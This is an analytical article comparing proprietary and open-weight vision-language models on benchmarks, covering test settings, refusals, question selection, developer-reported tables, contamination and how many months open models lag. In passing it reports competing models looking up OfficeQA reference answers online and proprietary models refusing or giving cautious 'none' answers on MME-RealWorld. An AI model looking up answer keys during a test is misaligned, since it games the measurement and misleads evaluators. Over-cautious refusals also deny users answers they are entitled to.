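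This may help explain the gap of almost 45 points in Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, where Astra scored 87.2% and K3 42.4% on the visual reasoning task at low effort. That result does not measure the gap at K3's default setting.

Turning reasoning off can change which model answers. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that when users turned off K3's reasoning, Moonshot passed their requests to a different model, K2.8. With K3.1 Pro, turning reasoning off produces an error instead, which is easier for a tester to notice.

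### Image size, prompts and sampling

Larger pictures use more tokens, and the software that prepares them usually limits the number. If each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, a screenshot measuring 3,840 by 2,160 needs 8,100 tokens. A limit of 2,025 would force the software to halve the width and height. Anyone running an open-weight model can usually raise the limit, but the developer of a proprietary model decides how much control customers get. Two models on their default settings may therefore receive the same picture at quite different resolutions.

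In *VISTA-Bench* (unrelated to Scale Labs' VISTA), Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned written questions into pictures and varied the size of the letters from 9 to 64 points. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and improved up to 32 or 48, then levelled off or fell slightly because large letters broke the text into more lines. A handwriting-style font also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on general-knowledge questions from 68.5% to 64.5%. Both models tested are open-weight, so the experiment shows that legibility matters, but not whether it matters more for open-weight or proprietary models.

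The same prompt can help one model more than another. Liu and colleagues tried five prompts and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning substantially improved InternVL3.5-8B on two tests but made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B. On SciVideoBench, GPT-4o trailed the open-weight InternVL3-78B, and a similar request reduced that gap by 10 points.

One remedy is to tune the prompt for each model on a separate set of practice questions. This is fair only if every model gets the same amount of tuning, but testers usually know some models better than others.

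Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's list of probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most likely token, while at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A second setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before the draw. At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

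A model reading a blurred digit might give "7" a probability of 60% and "1" a probability of 40%. At temperature 0, it always answers 7, while at temperature 1 it answers 7 on 60% of tries. Temperature 0 therefore does better than temperature 1 if the digit is a 7 and worse if it is a 1. Over a whole test, these effects partly cancel out.

None of the tests described so far varied only the temperature, so its effect on the gap is unknown. Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much random sampling can change a score. For example, Kimi K2.5's score varied by about 4 points over three runs of Scale Labs' VISTA. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and Moonshot averaged three runs for most of K3's visual tests.

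### Tools for looking closer

Some tests let a model run short Python programs and see the results while it works on a question. To read a small label in the corner of a photograph, the model might crop and enlarge that corner, then look again. It could also measure the height of a chart's bar in pixels or do a calculation. This makes up for some weaknesses in seeing and arithmetic, provided the program can open the original file and not a shrunken copy.

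Moonshot AI reports results on four visual tests with and without Python. The table compares K3 with the best proprietary model in each case, either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Kimi K3 without Python (%) | Kimi K3 with Python (%) | Gap without (points) | Gap with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, college-level questions | 81.6 | 83.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| CharXiv, charts | 84.8 | 91.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
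| MathVision, mathematics | 94.3 | 97.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| ZeroBench, very hard puzzles | 23 | 41 | 0 | 5 |

Every model improved on every test, but the gap narrowed on two tests and widened on the other two. The largest change, on ZeroBench, amounts to five questions out of 100 under a lenient rule that counts a question as correct if one of five tries succeeds.

Python made a much bigger difference to Claude Opus 4.8, raising its MathVision score from 86.7% to 97.1% and cutting K3's lead from 7.6 points to 0.7. Someone choosing between the two models for mathematical diagrams would first want to know whether their software lets the model run code.

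### When a model refuses

Proprietary services sometimes refuse a question because of a usage policy, such as a request to name a person in a photograph. Testers can score refusals in several ways, and the choice can change which model leads on the same set of answers. Suppose a proprietary model answers 60% of all questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and refuses 10%, while an open-weight model refuses nothing and scores 62%. If refusals count as errors, the open-weight model leads by 2 points. If the tester leaves out the refused questions for the proprietary model only, that model scores 60/90, or 67%, and leads by about 5 points.

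A third method passes the refused question to another model. The software Moonshot used for several of its coding tests automatically sent a request to Claude Opus 4.8 if Claude Fable 5 refused it. The K3 table labels the whole Fable 5 column "with fallback" but does not give the number of visual questions affected, if any.

That number could affect the gap. On Moonshot's version of WorldVQA, a test of naming rare things, Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Opus 4.8 39.1% and K3 51.0%. If one question in ten had gone to Opus, and Opus had answered those with its usual accuracy, its correct answers would have added 3.9 points to Fable's score. Counting those answers as errors would shrink Fable's lead over K3 from 5.7 points to 1.8. One in ten is probably far too high for questions about birds and logos, but it would not be surprising for photographs of people.

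In Humanity's First Exam, refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points under the strictest scoring rule. A refusal is usually as unhelpful to a buyer as an error, though less dangerous than a confident wrong answer, so it makes sense to count refusals as errors in the main score and publish their number beside it.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Test makers often keep only questions that leading models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is of little use. This practice, called adversarial selection, lowers all models' scores to some extent, but it has the largest effect on the models used to select the questions.

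Suppose researchers try 1,000 draft questions on four models, discard the 400 that all four answer correctly, and keep the other 600. One of the four was right on 700 of the drafts, so it gets 300 of the remaining 600 right, or 50%. A fifth model, which the researchers did not use, was also right on 700 drafts, but on only 360 of the discarded 400. It therefore gets 340 of the remaining 600 right, or 57%, and appears almost 7 points better than the other model, although both had the same score on all 1,000 drafts.

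The bias depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. If the fifth model had answered all 400 discarded questions correctly, its score would have fallen to 50% too. A model closely related to one used to select the questions is likely to share most of that model's drop in score, and an unrelated model less of it. A stricter selection rule increases the bias. If researchers kept only the questions that one particular model failed, that model would score close to zero unless its answers changed between runs.

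In WorldBench, the effects of question selection and test settings are hard to separate. Each question was revised until at least one leading model failed, and Yin and colleagues mark the four entries used for this: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 at low effort, Kimi K2.5 and the plain version of Qwen3.5-VL-Plus. The results also include two of those models at a setting that was not used to revise the questions.

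| Model | Setting used in writing questions (%) | Other setting (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.0 (low effort) | 58.2 (high effort) | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus | 48.7 (plain) | 59.3 (reasoning) | 10.6 |

The open-weight Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which WorldBench's makers did not use to select questions, scored 56.6%, between GPT-5.4's two results. Less reasoning and the selection of questions against the low-effort setting would both be expected to lower GPT-5.4's score at that setting, and WorldBench's results don't show how much each contributes.

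If effort explains the whole 5.2 points, the free Qwen model really is better than GPT-5.4 at low effort. If selection explains all of it, GPT-5.4 at low effort would score about 58% on questions written without its help, and GPT-5.4 would beat the Qwen model at either effort setting. GPT-5.4's high-effort score may also be slightly too low, because the model will make many of the same mistakes at both settings.

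Results from other tests suggest that reasoning effort alone could produce differences of this size. GPT-5-mini gained 5.1 points from higher effort on VisReason, whose questions came from websites and exams. On Wizwand's list, the reasoning variant of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11.3 points higher than the plain one. Neither result comes from running GPT-5.4 on the same questions, so the evidence is only suggestive. To settle the question, researchers could run GPT-5.4 at both effort levels on questions that nobody had tried on it before.

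Question selection has probably made WorldBench's main gap look smaller than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proprietary leader, was one of four models used to select the questions, which probably lowered its score, but it still beat the Qwen model by 7.4 points. Among models not used for selection, the proprietary Gemini 3 Flash beat the open-weight Qwen3.5-VL-27B by 5.2 points, though both are related to models that were used and may have been partly disadvantaged too. Among the open-weight models, selection probably hurt Kimi K2.5 most, and its 52.5% might have been a few points higher on neutral questions.

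The Korean forum test has a clearer bias, since Choi and colleagues removed questions that three older proprietary models answered well. Newer models from the same companies may share some of those models' weaknesses, so the true gap on this test could be wider than 10 points. VeriSciQA's check with o4-mini may have had the opposite effect, making the gap look wider than it is.

### What developers put in their tables

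When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of competitors. These tables are often the first visual results available for a new model, and they spread quickly to other sites. LLM Stats, which collects scores, lists MathVision results for 26 models and marks all of them as self-reported. The same score on five websites may therefore come from a single measurement by the developer.

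Moonshot's October announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro is mostly about tasks other than visual questions. Its headline chart covers 14 tests of coding, science and office tasks. Two tests that involve reading images are BenchCAD and OfficeQA Pro v2. In BenchCAD, the model sees an object drawn from several angles and writes a program that rebuilds it in three dimensions. In OfficeQA Pro v2, the model finds numbers in scanned financial documents and calculates with them.

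Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On BenchCAD without tools, K3.1 Pro scored 72.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 73.0%, according to 字母榜. Franzen gives the scores with tools as 92.7% for K3.1 Pro, 96.2% for Opus 5.5 and 95.9% for Astra. Tools therefore widened Opus 5.5's lead over K3.1 Pro from 0.2 points to 3.5. On OfficeQA Pro v2, K3.1 Pro scored 64.4%, which was 2.2 points above Opus 5.5 (62.2%) and 10 points above Astra (54.4%).

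The footnotes, summarised in Maier's newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), make the OfficeQA result less impressive. Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model use tools. Competing models' scores came partly from Moonshot's own runs and partly from public rankings and other companies' documents. On OfficeQA, Moonshot scored a competing model's run as zero if the model had looked up the reference answers online.

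That rule is sensible, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can read the document. But its effect depends on how many runs it removed and whether Moonshot searched K3.1 Pro's runs just as carefully. K3.1 Pro leads Opus by 2.2 points, so a few cases could change the order. Blocking the relevant web pages for every model would have been cleaner.

An independent test gives some support to the claim about documents. Franzen reports that on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about documents, Artificial Analysis measured 31% for the open-weight K3.1 Pro and 26% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The earlier version, Kimi K3, had scored 22% in Artificial Analysis' results. K3.1 Pro's lead is a notable change from WorldBench, where documents were the weakest area for open-weight models, but Franzen's comparison covers only K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5.

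Moonshot's table for the earlier Kimi K3 has many more visual tests. Besides the four that appear with and without Python, it includes these:

| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | Best proprietary in the table (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldVQA, naming rare things | 51.0 | Claude Fable 5, 56.7 | 5.7 |
| BabyVision, with Python | 85.7 | Claude Fable 5, 90.5 | 4.8 |
| PerceptionBench, basic perception | 58.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.7 | 1.2 |
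| OmniDocBench, converting documents | 91.1 | Claude Fable 5, 89.8 | −1.3 |

K3 and most of its rivals ran at max effort, and GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh". The footnotes to the coding tests give sources for many of the rivals' scores, but the footnotes to the visual tests do not separate copied scores from new ones. According to these footnotes, the visual scores are averages over three runs, which suggests that Moonshot ran most of the visual tests itself. If so, the conditions were probably more alike than in the K3.1 Pro table.

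A bigger problem is that the K3 table leaves out Gemini. Moonshot's table for Kimi K2.5, six months earlier, included Gemini 3 Pro, which was ahead on MMMU-Pro, CharXiv and MathVision. In Roboflow's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat K3 by 20.8 points (76.8% to 56.0%). GPT-6 Astra, which came out after K3, beat it by 20.1 points on a different mix of tasks (86.6% to 66.5%). These tests include skills such as locating objects, and K3 may not have run at full effort in all of them. Still, they make it hard to believe that the small gaps in the K3 table apply to visual work in general.

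### Copied scores and new ones

Some of the competitors' scores in the K2.5 table come from Moonshot's own tests. NVIDIA's copy of the table marks these scores with an asterisk. According to the footnotes, which FriendliAI reprints, Moonshot ran the tests because no public scores existed, and it used the same conditions as for K2.5. The unmarked scores came from elsewhere. The competitors were GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting.

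On MMMU-Pro, CharXiv, MathVision and MathVista, Moonshot copied five of the proprietary models' scores and measured seven itself. K2.5 did better against the scores Moonshot measured than against those it copied, and this was true for every rival.

| Rival | K2.5's average lead over copied scores (points) | K2.5's average lead over Moonshot's own measurements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
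| GPT-5.2 | −1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.2 | −0.8 |

A developer knows how to get good results from its own model but has less reason to look for the settings that suit a competitor's. The competitor publishes scores from settings that suit its own model. Either practice could produce this pattern without anyone cheating.

It could also come from the choice of tests. Moonshot measured all three rivals on MathVista, where K2.5 happened to be strong. Without MathVista, K2.5 still does better against Moonshot's measurements, but the advantage shrinks to about a point in the comparisons with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the averages rest on just one or two scores, so this is only a reason for caution about such tables.

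Artificial Analysis (2026) independently reran K2.5 and K3 on MMMU-Pro and got lower scores than Moonshot had reported. It measured 75% for K2.5, compared with Moonshot's 78.5%, and 81% for K3, compared with Moonshot's 81.6%. The K3 difference could be little more than rounding.

The K2.5 rerun also changes the comparison with other companies. In Moonshot's table, K2.5 is 4.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.0 behind GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis, which tested all the models the same way, described K2.5 as level with both and slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot's table was therefore close to the independent result for GPT-5.2 but too favourable to K2.5 against Claude. A buyer whose decision depends on 3 or 4 points should wait for an independent test.

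Missing scores can mislead too. According to FriendliAI's copy of the footnotes, Moonshot could not finish some tests of GPT-5.2 because the service was unstable, so it left those cells blank. This is better than counting failed requests as wrong answers, but the best proprietary score in such a row is only the best among the models that finished.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

Public tests and their answers circulate on the web, and developers train models on huge amounts of web material, so a model's training data may include a test question or a close copy. This contamination raises the model's score without making it better at reading new pictures. It affects the gap only if it raises one class's scores more than the other's. Developers of both classes usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

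The best sign that a model has memorised test questions would be a loss of accuracy on new questions that are equally hard. Harder questions would lower scores even for a model that had memorised nothing. If a proprietary model loses 3 points on the new questions and an open-weight one loses 8, the old test understated the gap by 5 points.

VISTA-Bench comes close to this design. Liu and colleagues took 1,500 questions from four public tests and presented each one both as ordinary text and as a picture of that text. The content is the same, but a model that had memorised the text might not recognise it in a picture.

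| Model | Class | Question as text (%) | Question as picture (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | open-weight | 73.9 | 71.3 | 2.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | open-weight | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |

The gap between the best models grows from 2.3 points to 4.8, which might mean that the open-weight leader depended more on familiar text. Average losses were nearly equal, though, at about 6.7 points for the two proprietary models and 6.8 for the three large open-weight ones. Smaller open-weight models lost between 0.3 and 31.0 points. Losses vary so much within each class that whether a model is proprietary or open-weight explains very little of the variation.

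A loss may also come from difficulty reading text in pictures rather than from contamination. Qwen3.5's results fit neither explanation well. On text-only knowledge questions from MMLU, an old and widely copied test, it lost only 0.6 points when the question became a picture, so it could evidently read the pictures and did not need the familiar text. But it lost 11.0 points on knowledge questions that also came with an image. It may have had trouble combining the picture of the question with the accompanying image, as models did in OMIBench, although it lost only about 2 points on simpler questions that also had two pictures.

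Another approach is to compare a model's rank on an old public test with its rank on a new one. Humanity's Sixth Sense came out in October 2026, three months after Kimi K3, so K3 is unlikely to have trained on the test's questions.

| Rival | K3's lead on MMMU-Pro (points) | K3's lead on Humanity's Sixth Sense (points) | Ground lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 | −9.0 | 9.4 |
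| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.4 | −4.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

K3 lost ground to all three proprietary models between MMMU-Pro and Humanity's Sixth Sense, as one would expect if it had seen more of MMMU-Pro than they had. But if an inflated MMMU-Pro score for K3 were the main cause, it should have lost a similar amount against each. It lost 9.4 points against one Claude model and 0.7 against another, which looks more like a difference in ability between the two Claude models. The tests also measure different skills. MMMU-Pro draws on college subjects, while Humanity's Sixth Sense tests whether a model can infer what an everyday scene implies, and a model can be better at one than the other without having memorised anything.

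## Has the gap narrowed over time?

On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, the best proprietary model led the best open-weight one by about 21 points in November 2023. By February 2026, two strong models, one from each class, were 1.4 points apart. Open-weight models have clearly improved, but when both models get most questions right, little room is left for a gap. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the gap in points has roughly halved since 2024, but the ratio of open-weight errors to proprietary errors has not fallen.

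If the gap differs between an old test and a new one, the cause could be the questions rather than the models, so the table shows early and recent scores on the same four older tests. An asterisk marks a score that the model's developer reported or probably reported.

| Test | Early scores, proprietary and open-weight (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Recent scores, proprietary and open-weight (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
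|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | GPT-4V 56.8, Qwen-VL-7B-Chat 35.9 | 20.9 | 1.48 | Seed 2.0 Lite 83.7\*, Qwen3.5-27B 82.3\* | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | GPT-4o 64.7, Qwen2-VL-72B 59.3 | 5.4 | 1.15 | Claude Fable 5.1 90.6, Kimi K3 88.2 | 2.5 | 1.27 |
| RealWorldQA | GPT-4o 75.4, LLaVA-OneVision 69.9 | 5.5 | 1.22 | Qwen3.6 Plus 85.4\*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 85.3\* | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9, Qwen2-VL-7B 59.0 | −6.1 | 0.87 | – | – | – |

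The error ratio is the number of open-weight errors per proprietary error.

### MMMU since 2023

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, covering 30 subjects and including pictures such as chemical structures and sheet music. The researchers themselves ran the models included at launch. Their paper also lists an accuracy of 59% for Google's Gemini Ultra, which would make the early gap between proprietary and open-weight models about 23 points.

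They later added newer models, using the developers' own scores, and wrote that open-weight models were narrowing the gap. The gap with GPT-4V had narrowed, with the open-weight VILA1.5 only 4.9 points behind. But OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-4o, which scored 69.1%, 17.2 points more than VILA1.5. VILA1.5 made 1.56 times as many errors as GPT-4o, and by that ratio open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind since the launch.

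The recent MMMU scores come from AI Stats, a site that collects published results. They may understate the gap, because Seed 2.0 Lite is a lighter model and a proprietary flagship may have scored higher. If the best proprietary model scored 88%, the gap with Qwen3.5-27B would be 5.7 points and the error ratio would be 1.48, the same as in 2023. The gap has therefore narrowed in points, but perhaps not in relative errors.

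A gap can also be small because both models do badly. On MMMU's easy questions, GPT-4V led the best open-weight model by 35 points (76.1% to 41.3%). On the hard questions, it led by only 1.8 points (31.2% to 29.4%), and both scores were not far above the roughly 24% expected from guessing. If the test had contained only hard questions, proprietary and open-weight models would have looked nearly equal in 2023.

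### Convergence or saturation?

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If the proprietary model gets a share e of the questions wrong and the open-weight model makes r times as many errors, then

gap = (r − 1) × e

The gap can therefore shrink because r falls, meaning the open-weight model is catching up, or because e falls, which happens when every model improves. Correcting for guessing divides both error rates by the same number, so it changes the gap but not r.

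MMMU-Pro allows a fairly clean check of whether the gap has narrowed. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it from MMMU by removing questions that language models could answer without the picture. Four open-weight language models tried each question ten times, and the researchers dropped a question if at least three of the four usually got it right. People then raised the number of options from four to ten, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In a further version, the model receives only a photograph or screenshot of the whole question. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the photographs and screenshots.

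One of the four filtering models, Qwen2-72B, is closely related to the leading open-weight entry, Qwen2-VL-72B. The filter might therefore have put Qwen2-VL-72B at a disadvantage, but the effect seems small, since GPT-4o's lead over it grew only from 4.6 points on the original MMMU to 5.4 on the filtered questions with four options.

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) provides later scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran 93 entries on the four-option version with the same prompt and a temperature of 0. Its score for GPT-4o, 64.0%, is close to the 64.7% in the original paper, so the two sets of results can be compared. (It also ran two dated versions of GPT-4o. The November 2024 one scored 1.9 points lower than the August one, a difference that could be chance.)

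The next table uses the original paper for 2024 and Vals AI's results for the later dates.

| Date | Best proprietary (%) | Best open-weight (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o, 64.7 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 59.3 | 5.4 | 1.15 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 81.3 | Llama 4 Maverick, 71.7 | 9.7 | 1.52 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 87.6 | Kimi K2.5, 84.3 | 3.3 | 1.27 |
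| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.2 | Kimi K2.6, 86.3 | 1.9 | 1.16 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 90.6 | Kimi K3, 88.2 | 2.5 | 1.27 |

Between 2024 and September 2026, the gap fell from 5.4 points to 2.5. If the error ratio had stayed at 1.15, general improvement alone would have cut the gap to 1.4 points. Saturation therefore explains the whole decline, and the open-weight models fell slightly further behind as measured by the error ratio. That rise in the ratio could be chance, because with about 1,700 questions the 95% range is roughly 1.06 to 1.26 for 2024 and 1.04 to 1.54 for September 2026.

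Open-weight models look better if the comparison starts in April 2025. Both the gap and the error ratio have fallen since then, which saturation alone would not produce. Some of this decline may reflect Vals AI's choice of models, since its list does not include the large Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models of 2025. In the table, the gap generally widens after a proprietary release and narrows again after an open-weight one.

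A few of Vals AI's scores look like technical failures. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, worse than random guessing, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. Vals AI also limited reasoning models' answers to 16,384 tokens. Kimi K2.6 used about 10,200 tokens per question on average, so some of its longest answers may have been cut off.

Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. It puts the standard error of a score at about 1 point, so most differences among the top 20 models are hard to distinguish from chance.

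Artificial Analysis still runs MMMU-Pro, and its results for the newest models show a wider gap. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89% on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, 8 points above Kimi K3 at 81%. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro would narrow the gap to about 5 points, going by Moonshot's own score of 84.1%, which LLM Reference reproduces. When MMMU-Pro launched in 2024, the gap was 5.6 points on the official score, which averages the ten-option and picture-only versions. This evidence shows little or no convergence.

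Scores from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are not directly comparable. Kimi K3 scores 88.2% at Vals AI but 81% at Artificial Analysis. Comparing its Vals AI score with GPT-6.2 Astra's 89% from Artificial Analysis would show a gap of less than one point instead of eight.

The Arena votes are stronger evidence that the gap has narrowed, since the top proprietary model's expected share of votes fell from 77% in 2024 to 56% in 2026. However, votes can also stop showing differences in accuracy once both models in a comparison answer most users' questions correctly.

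### RealWorldQA

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, introduced RealWorldQA in April 2024 to test basic spatial understanding of everyday scenes. Many of its 700 or so pictures come from cameras on vehicles. Grok-1.5V scored 68.7%, ahead of GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro 1.5, as Encord's *Grok-1.5 Vision* (2024) reported. According to The Decoder, the comparison was xAI's own, so a company had written the test, run it and come first.

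The earliest figures that compare proprietary and open-weight models are from September 2024. Wizwand's *Vision Understanding on RealworldQA* lists the proprietary GPT-4o at 75.4% and the open-weight LLaVA-OneVision at 69.9%.

The recent gap of 0.1 points, from LLM Stats, amounts to less than one question. It is also weak evidence about proprietary and open-weight models in general, because Alibaba made all three of the top models on the list, and the gap is between its hosted Qwen3.6 Plus and its downloadable Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. However, a fairly small open-weight model now scores about 10 points higher than GPT-4o did in 2024.

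### MME-RealWorld, where open-weight models led

Open-weight models were already ahead of GPT-4o in 2024 on one large test, *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 29,429 human-written questions about 13,366 unusually detailed pictures, averaging about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. The object each question is about could take up no more than a tenth of the picture. One question is how many vehicles are in a surveillance image that contains 133.

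| Type of question | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs | 81.4 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 44.8 | 28.9 | 25.7 |
| Diagrams and tables | 70.2 | 46.7 | 67.4 |
| Surveillance images | 37.3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Driving scenes | 34.6 | 22.4 | 40.8 |
| All perception questions | 59.0 | 46.4 | 52.9 |
| All reasoning questions | 40.4 | 37.6 | 44.1 |

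On perception, the open-weight Qwen2-VL-7B led GPT-4o by 12.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best proprietary model, by 6.1. With 20,767 questions, the margin of error is about 1 point. Six other open-weight models scored higher than GPT-4o on perception, including InternVL-2, which came second overall. On reasoning, Claude led Qwen2-VL-7B by 3.7 points, mostly because it did better on charts and tables.

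These scores probably understate the proprietary models' visual ability. Their services limited upload sizes, so the researchers had to compress some images, the largest of which were 139-megabyte satellite images. The models also refused to answer some questions on privacy or safety grounds. They often chose the fifth option, that none of the other answers was right, although it was correct for at most 5% of questions.

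On the satellite questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14.0% and GPT-4o mini 6.7%, while random guessing among five options would score about 20%. Weak image recognition alone would not produce scores so far below chance. Some of the open-weight lead therefore came from upload limits and cautious answers, though customers using those services would have had the same problems.

MME-RealWorld cannot show a trend without recent scores for current flagship models. It does show that proprietary models did not always lead in 2024, and that the gap depended on the kind of picture, as it still does.

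### How many months behind?

The most direct estimate of the lag on visual questions comes from a test of furniture assembly. The research group Epoch AI published the result in September 2026 and summarises it in *Open-weight models*. Models answered questions about 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being built. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. With so few photographs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points, if each photograph counts once. The best score rose by an average of 10 points about every two months, so the lag is uncertain by at least about two months.

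Vals AI's results allow similar estimates for MMMU-Pro:

- Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026, according to Mehta (2026), in *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*. The first proprietary model to score at least as high was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag was two to three months.
- Kimi K2.6 followed in April and was still below Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of about five months.
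- For Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI promised by 27 July, the first match is Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, a lag of five to six months.

The last estimate is uncertain because Kimi K3's 0.6-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is well within sampling error. If the two models are equally accurate, the lag is eight months instead of five or six. When scores are close to the maximum, a handful of questions can change the estimated lag by about three months.

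On the original MMMU, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.0% in June 2025, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 82.3% nearly nine months later, in February 2026. These are only the earliest dates for that level in the scores above, so the true lag could be longer or shorter. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, no tested model that is certainly open-weight had matched Claude Fable 5 by October, four months after its June release, so the lag at that level was at least four months among the models tested.

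Estimates of the gap for AI in general are mostly shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one users could download that day was 93 days behind.

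| Area | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | about 3 months |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| MMMU-Pro, July 2026 | calculated from Vals AI | 5 to 8 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index for that field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, depending on task length.

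The lag has not fallen steadily either. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis' scores, estimates it at nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Raschka's figure for DeepSeek-R1, released the following month, is 130 days. Estimates for the same model also vary with the method. SemiAnalysis used different tests and judged that DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

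Straight-line forecasts have done badly under these conditions. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted from an earlier trend that open-weight models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that day.

### Why a general index cannot settle the question

A general index can rank a model highly even if it cannot process images. Raschka's figures include Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, which accept only text, so a high score on the index cannot depend much on understanding images. GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model closest to the frontier in June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Moonshot's comparison table for Kimi K3, which ProPakistani reprints, has a dash in place of an MMMU-Pro score for GLM-5.2.

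The better-known Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is also a poor guide to vision. Of the ten tests in version 4.3.2, the document test GDP.pdf comes closest to everyday visual work, and MMMU-Pro does not count towards the total. A developer could therefore reduce the lag on this index by improving its model's coding without improving its chart reading.

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag differ by skill. Its average for AI in general is four months, but its figures for cybersecurity and furniture photographs are around seven. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests of various abilities and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Contamination would produce that difference, but it would also appear if the private tests happened to cover harder skills.

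The lag in vision is probably longer than Raschka's three months, because the furniture test and Kimi K3's MMMU-Pro score both suggest at least five months. Neither includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, though, and both are too imprecise to support a more exact figure than about half a year.

### What might explain the trend?

Image processing is the explanation with the most direct evidence. MME-RealWorld (Zhang et al.) compares open-weight models that have similar language models but process images differently. SliME-8B, which cuts large images into pieces and encodes each one, scored 40.3% on perception, while LLaVA-Next scored 30.1% with the same 8-billion-parameter language model. With an older language model, Mini-Gemini-7B-HD scored 31.1%, compared with 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models also differ in training data, so image processing may not account for the whole difference.

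Better image processing takes more computation. For images larger than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, SliME used about 2.5 times as much computation as LLaVA-1.5, and Mini-Gemini-HD used more than five times as much. LLaVA-Next used nearly twice as much as SliME but did worse, so results depend on the method as well as the amount of computation.

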